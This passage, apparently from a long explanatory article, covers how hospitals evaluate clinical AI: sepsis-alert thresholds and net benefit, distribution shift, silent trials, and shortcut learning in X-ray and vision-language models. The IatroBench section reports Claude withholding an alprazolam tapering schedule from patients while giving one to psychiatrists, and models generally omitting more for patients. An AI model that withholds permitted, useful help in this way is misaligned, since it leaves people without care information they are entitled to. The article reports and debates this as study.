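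The study by Tuttle and colleagues provides the numbers needed to try this on the second version of Epic's model. It covers 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals in the Boston area in late 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. Staff did not see the model's scores. The researchers counted a score of 25 or more as an alert, the level Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, which means about 650 true alerts, 399 missed cases and 3,832 false alerts, for a PPV of 14.5%. The researchers did not report the net benefits below, which are calculated from these rates.

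| Threshold risk p | False alerts as bad as one missed case | Net benefit per 1,000, Epic alert | Net benefit per 1,000, alerting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 19 | 23 |
| 5% | 19 | 14 | −18 |
| 10% | 9 | 7 | −75 |
| 20% | 4 | −10 | −209 |

The alert's net benefit reaches zero when the threshold risk equals its PPV, 14.5%. There were 5.9 false alerts for each true one, so the alerts break even if a missed case is 5.9 times as bad as a false alert, and do net harm if a missed case is less bad than that. Among patients without an alert, 1.5% had sepsis, so a hospital with a threshold risk below 1.5% would do better to treat every patient as flagged. Between these limits, where one missed case is as bad as roughly 6 to 68 false alerts, using the alert is better than flagging every patient or flagging none.

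That range includes most opinions about sepsis, but the calculation overstates the alert's value in several ways. It counts every case the alert flagged as a benefit, including those a doctor would have spotted anyway. It also treats a warning five minutes before sepsis as equal to one five hours before. Half of the true alerts in the study came two hours or less before onset, and a quarter came 45 minutes or less before. Finally, it treats all false alerts as equally harmful, although the tenth in a shift may do more harm than the first by making a nurse more likely to ignore the next alert.

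A PPV is also an average over everyone flagged. Patients who barely reach a score of 25 are presumably at lower risk than those who reach 80, so with a threshold risk of 10% the hospital might gain by raising the cut-off, even though the alert as a whole has a positive net benefit. One cut-off can also produce very different results by age. Patients over 69 made up about a quarter of the hospitalizations and, on the published rates, received about 60% of the false alerts. Among patients under 34, the alert missed 35 of 54 septic cases. These differences may be justified, since sepsis was ten times as common in the older group and the rule gives everyone the same threshold risk if each type of error is equally bad at every age. A hospital that considers a missed case in a 25-year-old worse than one in an 85-year-old would have to make that judgment explicit and set two thresholds.

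Few published studies report enough for a hospital to repeat this exercise. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.913. But the studies reported sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold too inconsistently for the review to base its main analysis on them. Nobody can calculate net benefit without those figures, even when the AUROC is high.

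### Counting patients or counting alerts

When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately instead of each patient, the model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

The patient-level analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed sepsis. Every hour from the second hour after admission, the prediction-level analysis tested whether the highest score of the previous two hours predicted the onset of sepsis in the next eight. The positive predictive value (PPV) was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

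The researchers argue that the first method overstates the model's performance because it selects scores using information that ward staff don't have, namely which eight hours come before sepsis. The method also discards any false alarm that a septic patient set off earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off an alert, because they typically left within hours, while those with sepsis stayed for about a week.

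Hospitals often mute an alert temporarily after staff dismiss it, so that it doesn't keep repeating. When the researchers simulated this by silencing each alert for eight hours after it fired, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and that the mute then hides the later, correct one. A hospital could let the alert fire again during the mute after a further sharp rise in the score, although the study did not test this.

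Whether a hospital buys the product can depend on whether it counts patients or hourly predictions. With a threshold risk of 5%, the alert is worth having if the hospital counts patients, because the PPV of 14.5% is above the threshold, but not if it counts hourly predictions, where the PPV is 4%. But the same threshold risk should not really apply to both. A patient whose score stays at 30 for ten hours counts as ten false alerts in the hourly analysis, and the tenth probably takes less of a nurse's time than the first, because she has already examined the patient. Missing one hourly prediction also does less harm than missing the patient altogether, if another alert follows soon after.

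Prediction-level results have other weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge. They depend on the time windows chosen, so an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false even though it might have been useful. The fall to 0.62 is also unusually steep. Tuttle and colleagues cite the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, which found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 per prediction with a 12-hour window, and another study that found 0.84 for a version trained on local data. Tuttle and colleagues studied one regional system and the standard version of the model. A hospital could ask for both analyses, and also for how many alerts a nurse will see per shift and how many of them will be new, which neither analysis gives directly.

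### When the model learns the wrong thing

The calculations so far assume that the label "sepsis" is accurate. In the Tufts data, a patient counted as septic once doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and a short bedside score of organ trouble had risen by at least two points. Epic used the same definition to develop the model. Because the definition depends partly on what doctors ordered, the model partly learned to predict when doctors would suspect an infection.

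If nobody suspected an infection in the transplant patient with a score of 6, nobody would order cultures or antibiotics, and the data would list her as a patient without sepsis. Her low score would then count as correct and raise the model's specificity. No choice of threshold could reveal the error, because sensitivity, PPV and net benefit all rely on the same label. Tuttle and colleagues accept that their definition may have missed some cases of sepsis. To find such cases, a hospital would need doctors to read the records of some patients who never met the definition, perhaps starting with those who died or went unexpectedly to intensive care.

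*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic case of a program predicting the wrong target. American health systems used the program to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at the same score the Black patients were sicker. The program could predict costs well and still pass over people who needed help, so a report on its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

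Sometimes a model has no good target to predict. Challen and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which experts define loosely and diagnose inconsistently, so a model trained on their labels has no reliable standard to learn from. A buyer should at least find out exactly what event the model predicts, who recorded it, and which patients could have had the disease without the event appearing in their records.

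### Weighing the errors of language models

According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The editorial cites a study in which chatbots unsafely recommended that infants drink water and, in other answers, left out the emergency precautions for a miscarriage. Omissions are harder to spot than unsafe advice because everything in the answer may be true.

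A chatbot has no alert threshold to adjust, but a tester can still count its worst errors more heavily. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases in which a family doctor or other generalist had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model makes an error of omission when it leaves out an action the raters considered appropriate, and an error of commission when it recommends one they considered inappropriate. The scoring weights mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24.

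In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue. One model advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Another advised going ahead more slowly, with extra drugs to soften the reaction. Following the advice of the main systems tested to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused it in 37%, more than following any of the models. Omissions made up over 80% of the severe errors, so a test for dangerous statements alone would have missed most of the potential harm.

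These percentages are not rates of injury. The grading software often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. Wu and colleagues chose the 1:8:24 weighting because it kept the ranking of models stable, and did not ask patients or doctors whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The weights are suitable for comparing products, but a hospital should not use them to set its own threshold.

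*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores the two kinds of error separately, omissions from 0 to 4 and harmful advice from 0 to 3. Anthropic's Claude Opus averaged 0.79 for omissions and 0.16 for harmful advice. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude warned of this and suggested places to seek a prescription, but in all five graded answers it declined to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave one every time. All five models that Gringras could compare left out more when answering patients than when answering doctors.

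Gringras wrote the scenarios to provoke this kind of withholding, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. It is also debatable whether Claude was wrong, since the benchmark's own model answer calls ten days too short for a safe full reduction. The graders disagreed badly about omissions. Claude graded the responses in detail, including its own, and a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found no harmful omission in 87% of the responses that Claude had marked as having one. Two doctors scored 100 responses with Gemini's scoring guide and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames the guide for the graders' disagreement, because it gives a low harm score to any refusal that directs the user to practical help. A single omission score is weak evidence until graders agree on what a complete answer contains.

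A missed case does the most harm in an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in January 2026. For each written case, it had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. It recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It recommended more than needed in 65% of the cases that required only home care, although it sent none of those to the emergency department. Where doctors had judged both a visit within 24 to 48 hours and the emergency department acceptable, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time, the opposite of what the dermatologists tended to do.

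The widely reported 52% comes from four written cases covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 misses were for asthma. In a separate set of textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health missed none. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same four cases to six other models. Misses made up 17% of responses in the original format, 21% when the models gave a one-letter answer to a patient-style message, and 50% when they answered that message in their own words. All of the free-text misses advised seeing someone the same day, which was scored as the 24-to-48-hour category, and many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it is safe,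 but they do show that one miss can be far less dangerous than another.

Some newer tests report dangerous misses separately. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, 1 of them severely. Grok 4.1 did so in 11, 5 of them severely. *Large language models for late-life depression* also separated omissions in a crisis from other errors. ChatGPT made a major safety error in 5 of 90 responses, but only 12 of the 30 responses assessed for crisis advice were complete, a gap that a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

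Errors in the other direction also harm patients, because some make unnecessary trips and others wait longer behind them. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes a randomised trial in which people judged how urgent a case was before and after consulting either ChatGPT or a symptom-checking app. After consulting ChatGPT, participants recognised 8% of home-care cases, down from 16%. They also recognised 91% of emergencies, up from 68%, but the trial included too few emergencies to rule out chance.

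## Testing a model on local patients before it is used

An alert threshold that balances missed cases against false alerts is right only for patients like those whose records were used to set it. A hospital that copies the threshold from elsewhere may have older patients, a different laboratory or different record-keeping habits. Any of these forms of distribution shift can change the rates of missed cases and false alerts. The most direct way to measure their effect is to run the model on local patients before anyone acts on its output.

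### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for the model's input data about a patient, such as age, pulse and blood results, and y for whether the patient develops sepsis. P(x) is the mix of patients, P(y) is the share who develop sepsis, and P(y|x) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with findings x.

In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the risk for any given set of findings does not:

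P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), while P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x)

Suppose a hospital surrounded by nursing homes buys a model trained at a hospital with few patients over 80. An 85-year-old with a given pulse and white cell count is at the same risk in both places, but the training data included too few such patients for the model to learn that risk well. Its errors on these patients hardly affected its average accuracy at the original hospital, but they affect it a great deal at the new one, which treats many more of them.

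In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but septic patients look the same as septic patients elsewhere, and so do well ones:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), while P_new(x|y) = P_old(x|y)

In this case, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because sensitivity is measured only in patients with sepsis and specificity only in patients without it, but the PPV changes. If an alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, 1,000 patients at a hospital where 7% have sepsis produce 42 true alerts and about 112 false ones, for a PPV of 27%. At a second hospital, where 2% have sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 12 true alerts and about 118 false ones, for a PPV of 9%. Staff there would have to assess about 11 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, instead of about 4.

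Predicted risks also become inaccurate, but a hospital can correct them if label shift is the only problem. It multiplies the model's predicted odds by the local odds of sepsis, then divides by the odds of sepsis where the model was developed. A patient with a 20% risk at the first hospital has odds of 0.25. With sepsis in 7% of patients at the first hospital and 2% at the second, the corrected odds are 0.25 × (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.07/0.93), or 0.068, which is a risk of about 6%.

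In concept shift, the same findings carry a different risk:

P_new(y|x) ≠ P_old(y|x)

A model may have learned that a normal temperature makes infection unlikely. For patients like the woman with the transplanted kidney, a normal temperature is much weaker evidence against infection, and a model that doesn't include their drugs as an input will underestimate their risk. Applying the same correction to every patient's odds won't fix this, because the error is large for some patients and absent for others.

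Concept shift can also come from differences in billing. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who studied Epic's first sepsis model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices vary across services and hospitals. If a developer uses billing codes to determine who had sepsis, two identical patients can have different outcomes in the data.

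Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared three collections of intensive-care records and found that values for one type of immature white blood cell ranged from 0 to 100% in one collection and from 0 to 10% in the others. They suspect that the laboratories reported the test differently. A different scanner can similarly alter an image, as with the eye-disease system that failed on another make of machine. Differences in reporting and in scanners change both the mix of inputs and what a given input means.

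Missing data can be just as disruptive. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, moved a model between intensive-care records from Boston and Amsterdam. Blood urea, one of the model's inputs, was missing for 0.5% of the Boston data and 86.5% of the Amsterdam data. The Amsterdam records also gave ages in bands to protect privacy, while the Boston records gave them in exact years. Referral patterns also matter, because smaller hospitals send complicated patients to specialist centres. A model may also have relied on a clue that exists only where it was trained, which is known as shortcut learning.

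A hospital can compare its input data with the developer's straight away, without knowing which patients had sepsis. It has to count sepsis cases to find label shift. Concept shift is the hardest to detect because the hospital has to compare predicted risks with outcomes in similar patients, which takes time and enough patients of each type.

### Epic's first model at Michigan

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals later installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's academic hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

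The alert went off in 18% of hospitalizations, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model missed 67% of septic patients in that study (a sensitivity of 33%), according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News). But at a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more septic patients.

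Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what the model was supposed to predict. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

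Tuttle and colleagues report that the first version's AUROC in outside studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The study that reached 0.83 identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, which are close to the records Epic had trained on. That study also took place at another hospital, so the definition may not fully explain the higher score. The cause matters because training on local records can help with a shift in the patients, but a model that learned to predict billing codes needs a better target.

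### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each health system can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four American health systems that had tuned it, and compared the results at whichever score threshold caught 60% of septic patients in each system.

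| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

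Michigan's alert would catch fewer than 60% of septic patients if it used Emory's threshold of 37. Emory's alert would catch more than 60% at Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would produce more false alerts than it does now. Epic's recommended score of 25 caught 62% of cases in the Tufts study but would catch fewer than 60% at Michigan. Tuning may have added to these differences, because a score of 30 may not mean the same thing at two health systems that have each adjusted the model to their own records.

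The sepsis rate alone does not explain the results. If the model's specificity at MetroHealth had been 88%, as it was at Oregon, the low sepsis rate there would have produced a PPV of about 8%. The actual PPV was 20%, because the model flagged a much smaller share of patients without sepsis. Most MetroHealth patients went home within hours, and the median patient there received 11 scores, compared with 93 at Michigan. A patient without sepsis therefore had many more chances to set off a false alert at Michigan. Wong and colleagues also think the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that begins in hospital, which was more common at Michigan and Oregon.

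Dutta and colleagues found the same effect of case mix within one group of hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 across all patients, 68% of whom had gone home from the emergency department, but 0.75 among patients admitted from there. A hospital that wants an alert for its wards should therefore ask whether the advertised AUROC includes patients who were never on a ward.

The second version did better than the first on the same patients at every site and threshold. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic changed the algorithm and the definition at the same time and Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy to test. Dutta and colleagues offer some evidence that local training helps. After they trained the model on about 250,000 of their own encounters, its AUROC was slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had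 reported, whereas an imported model would usually do worse.

Tuning did not fix other problems. In the data from Dutta and colleagues, no threshold raised the PPV above 50%. At the four health systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Epic's rule about missing blood counts excluded between 10% and 30% of septic patients from the analysis.

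The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high. Staff could see the alerts, and the definition of sepsis depended on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt orders that helped it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the launch, which suggests that this effect was small.

### Adapting a model with local data

Tranchellini and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared ways of adapting a sepsis model, using records of 216,536 intensive-care stays from one Swiss hospital, one American hospital and a group of American hospitals. Between any two of these three collections, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements differed clearly in average, spread, minimum and maximum. The differences between the Swiss and American collections were generally larger than those between the two American ones.

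Models that the researchers moved unchanged had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69, while models trained on all the local data reached 0.70 to 0.77. Between these extremes, a hospital can adjust an outside model with local data (fine-tuning) or fully train the same model again (retraining). If it can also obtain the outside hospital's records, it can pool them with its own or use domain adaptation, which trains on both sets of records while pushing the model to represent the two groups of patients in a similar way internally.

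The best method depended on the amount of local data. With up to 8,000 local stays, retraining worked best, followed by pooling. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, domain adaptation gave the best and most consistent results. With more than 32,000, pooling or training on local data alone did at least as well, although one type of neural network still did best with retraining. Fine-tuning, the usual method in earlier research, consistently did worse than the best alternative.

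This result does not count against Epic's second version, even though Wong and colleagues call its local step fine-tuning. Dutta and colleagues describe training a model made of decision trees on a very large local dataset, which is closer to what the Zurich researchers call training on local data alone. The Zurich study was also limited to stored records from intensive care and to covariate shift. It did not cover differences in how hospitals identify sepsis or changes in the relation between findings and risk. Because it compared models by measures that need no threshold, its results do not show where a hospital should set one.

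Tan and colleagues found that training a model on pooled data from Boston and Amsterdam recovered part of the performance lost when it was trained in one city and tested in the other, but local training was still better. For Boston patients, the AUROC was 0.83 with local training, 0.60 with Amsterdam training and 0.75 with both. For Amsterdam patients, it was 0.89 with local training, 0.77 with Boston training and 0.84 with both. False alarms remained a far bigger problem in Amsterdam, where septic shock was much rarer. The PPV there was about 2% at best, compared with 13% to 17% in Boston.

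Some models still perform well in a new health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system. Across 205,005 encounters, the AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all thresholds, was between 0.18 and 0.25, so false alerts would still have been common.

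This is good evidence that a sepsis model can work outside the hospital that built it. But the researchers included members of the Duke team, and emergency departments are a favourable setting. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes results like Duke's as uncommon among sepsis models, and a hospital can't tell in advance whether the model it has bought will perform as well.

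### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model scores patients in real time, but staff do not see the scores. Live data are better than stored records for this test because the records may include results that arrived or were entered too late for the model to use. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial covering 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, between March and August 2024.

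The hospital should first decide what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three established definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

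A hospital that chose its definition after seeing these results could report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same product. The AUROC was highest under the definition that put onset latest, perhaps because the model then had more hours of data. The PPV also varied, from 5.9% to 11.4%. Whichever definition the hospital chooses, doctors should read a sample of records to check that the computer applies it properly, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35 records.

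The trial then has to run long enough to include enough septic patients for a reasonably precise estimate of how many the alert catches, and the alert's version and settings have to stay the same throughout. If the alert catches 60% of 200 septic patients, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. With 50 septic patients, it is about 14 points, which is too wide for the hospital to tell a fairly good alert from a poor one.

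Some hospitals will find it hard to keep the trial silent. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues already relied on the first version for patient care, so they could not switch off all alerts to compare the two versions silently. Such a hospital can run the new model in the background while the old alert stays on, as long as it accounts for the old alert's influence on what doctors order.

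An alert is of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The hospital should therefore find the first sign of suspicion in each record, usually an order for antibiotics, blood cultures or a lactate test, and evaluate the model only on scores from before it. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the AUROC of the first version of Epic's sepsis model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, once the researchers removed scores that came after treatment had begun.

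The second version did better. At the four health systems, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and in the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. Dutta and colleagues concluded that their model's performance did not drop significantly either. However, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they ended the evaluation at the first lactate order. The average PPV rose, so the two measures lead to different conclusions about how much the model adds before that point.

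Next, the hospital should check how the model performs in different groups of patients. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates. In the Massachusetts trial, the AUROC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. It varied more with how patients came into the hospital and how urgent their cases were. Among patients whom triage nurses had placed in the most urgent category, it was 0.74.

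Groups with similar AUROCs can still differ in sensitivity and PPV at the same threshold, so the hospital should also calculate both for each group. It should add groups that its own doctors worry about, such as transplant patients, even if the vendor never reported on them. Many of these groups will have too few cases to judge how well the alert works. The Massachusetts trial, for example, recorded one case of sepsis among 1,397 obstetric admissions. For such groups, the hospital can extend the trial, or leave the alert off and rely on its existing checks.

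It makes sense to set the threshold only after this, using local results and the relative harm of each type of error. Different groups of patients may need different thresholds. In Massachusetts, the score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted from the emergency department. Even at 18, the alert would have flagged 36% of those admissions. The hospital should then check its threshold on a different set of patients, since a threshold chosen to perform well on one set will usually perform slightly worse on the next.

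Finally, the hospital should write down before the trial which results would stop the launch. A target alone is not enough, as Bayesian Health's clearance showed when its alert missed the sensitivity target and went on sale anyway. For example, a hospital might decide not to launch if:

- the alert catches fewer than half of septic patients before a doctor suspects sepsis;
- the PPV per patient is below the hospital's threshold risk;
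- in half of the correct alerts, the warning comes less than an hour before a doctor's first order;
- sensitivity in any group with at least 50 septic patients is more than 15 percentage points below the average;
- nurses would see more new alerts per shift than they have agreed to answer.

These limits are invented examples, and each hospital would have to decide its own. They should be based on how useful the model is locally rather than on whether it matches the vendor's figures. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a sepsis alert for children that performed worse in two emergency departments than its vendor had reported. After the launch, septic children still received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. The share who died fell from 6% to 4%, but this difference could be due to chance. The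 study compared patients before and after the launch, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement. A silent trial could not have detected any such benefit, because nobody acts on the scores during one.

### Which hospitals test, and which cannot

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, according to ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office. Healthcare Dive reported from the same data that 82% of these hospitals had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that 70.7% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 62.6% in 2023, and 56.9% had done so for bias, up from 45%.

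These figures probably overstate how many hospitals test their models properly. They come from a voluntary survey, usually completed by the chief information officer, and a hospital could count a quick check as an evaluation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey also accepted tests on data from the hospital "or health system", so a rural hospital might answer yes because its parent organisation tested the model at a city hospital with very different patients. Huang and colleagues also report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Those hospitals are unlikely to have tested the models properly.

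The surveys show which hospitals have fewer resources for AI, though they do not show directly which ones lack the resources to test it. In 2024, about half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that in 2025 hospitals belonging to a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than similar independent ones. Among hospitals that used it, those in a system were 43 percentage points more likely to have developed models themselves. Staff who can build a model can probably also test one, but independent hospitals often have no such staff.

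Even with enough money, the smallest hospitals would have too few cases to test a model quickly. The two critical access hospitals in the Massachusetts trial recorded 102 cases of sepsis between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one of them would need nearly two years to collect 200 cases, and the vendor might well replace the model before then. Small hospitals could instead run a silent trial together, using the same version of the model and the same definition of sepsis. They could then check each hospital's results separately, since the alert could fail badly at one hospital even if the combined results looked good.

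## Judging a model whose reasoning cannot be inspected

A silent trial reveals only the errors that occur in its patients. Doctors who could read the model might spot a dangerous rule before it affected anyone. Whether they can read it depends on why it is hard to read.

### Too complex, or kept secret

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin pointed out that people call a model a "black box" either because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because the company that sells it keeps its contents secret. A neural network that reads chest X-rays is the first kind. It passes the brightness of every pixel through millions of learned numbers, and hardly any of those numbers stands for something a radiologist would recognise. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was the second kind. It was a logistic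 regression, a weighted sum of items from the patient's record. A doctor could have read the list of weights in an afternoon, and might well have objected that it included antibiotic orders, but Epic kept the formula secret.

If a vendor keeps its model secret, a regulator or buyer can insist on disclosure, and a vendor that worries about competitors can show the model to an outside examiner in confidence. Disclosure helps much less when the problem is the model's complexity. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, studied eight systems whose learned numbers are public, and still had to run thousands of tests to find out which of them used the X-ray. A hospital considering a complex model can choose a simpler one instead, use software that tries to explain the output, or change the inputs and see how the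 output changes.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning arises because training favours any feature that predicts the right answer in the training data, even one unrelated to the disease.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) showed that a model can score well at detecting pneumonia by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The researchers' neural networks could identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two, but 0.815 at a third.

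Early systems for detecting covid-19 from X-rays had a similar fault. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that when the X-rays of infected and uninfected people came from different sources, models picked up on details such as the letters marking the patient's left or right side. The models did much worse on images from new hospitals.

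Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, can use another shortcut, which is to rely on clues in the question instead of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this by keeping the question the same and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. The answer should stay the same if both patients have the finding being asked about or both lack it, and should change if only one has it.

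| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed when the answer should stay the same | Correct answers changed when the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
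| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

A perfect system would score 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not it should have. Gemma did best, but it kept nearly half of its correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong. The model that received no image beat two that did. On a set of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it also beat Gemma, scoring 91.8% because it answered yes to nearly every question.

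These are freely available models answering yes-or-no questions, and the results don't show that any cleared X-ray product ignores the image. But larger commercial models can also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading commercial models, and beat radiologists by more than 10%.

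A model's ability to guess answers from the wording of questions is a stronger criticism of the benchmark than of the model, which may still use the X-ray when it has one. Better questions reduce guessing. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that models without images answered 11.5% to 33% of the open-ended questions correctly on two older radiology benchmarks, but 2% to 10% on a new one designed to prevent guessing. In *SurgCheck* (2026), which tested models on pictures of operations, rewording the questions to remove clues sharply cut one model's scores for naming the surgeon's action and its target, even though the model still had the picture. A hospital offered such a system should ask how a text-only model scored on the same test, since a vendor's score of 85% means little if a model can get 80% by guessing.

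### How heat maps and attribution scores work

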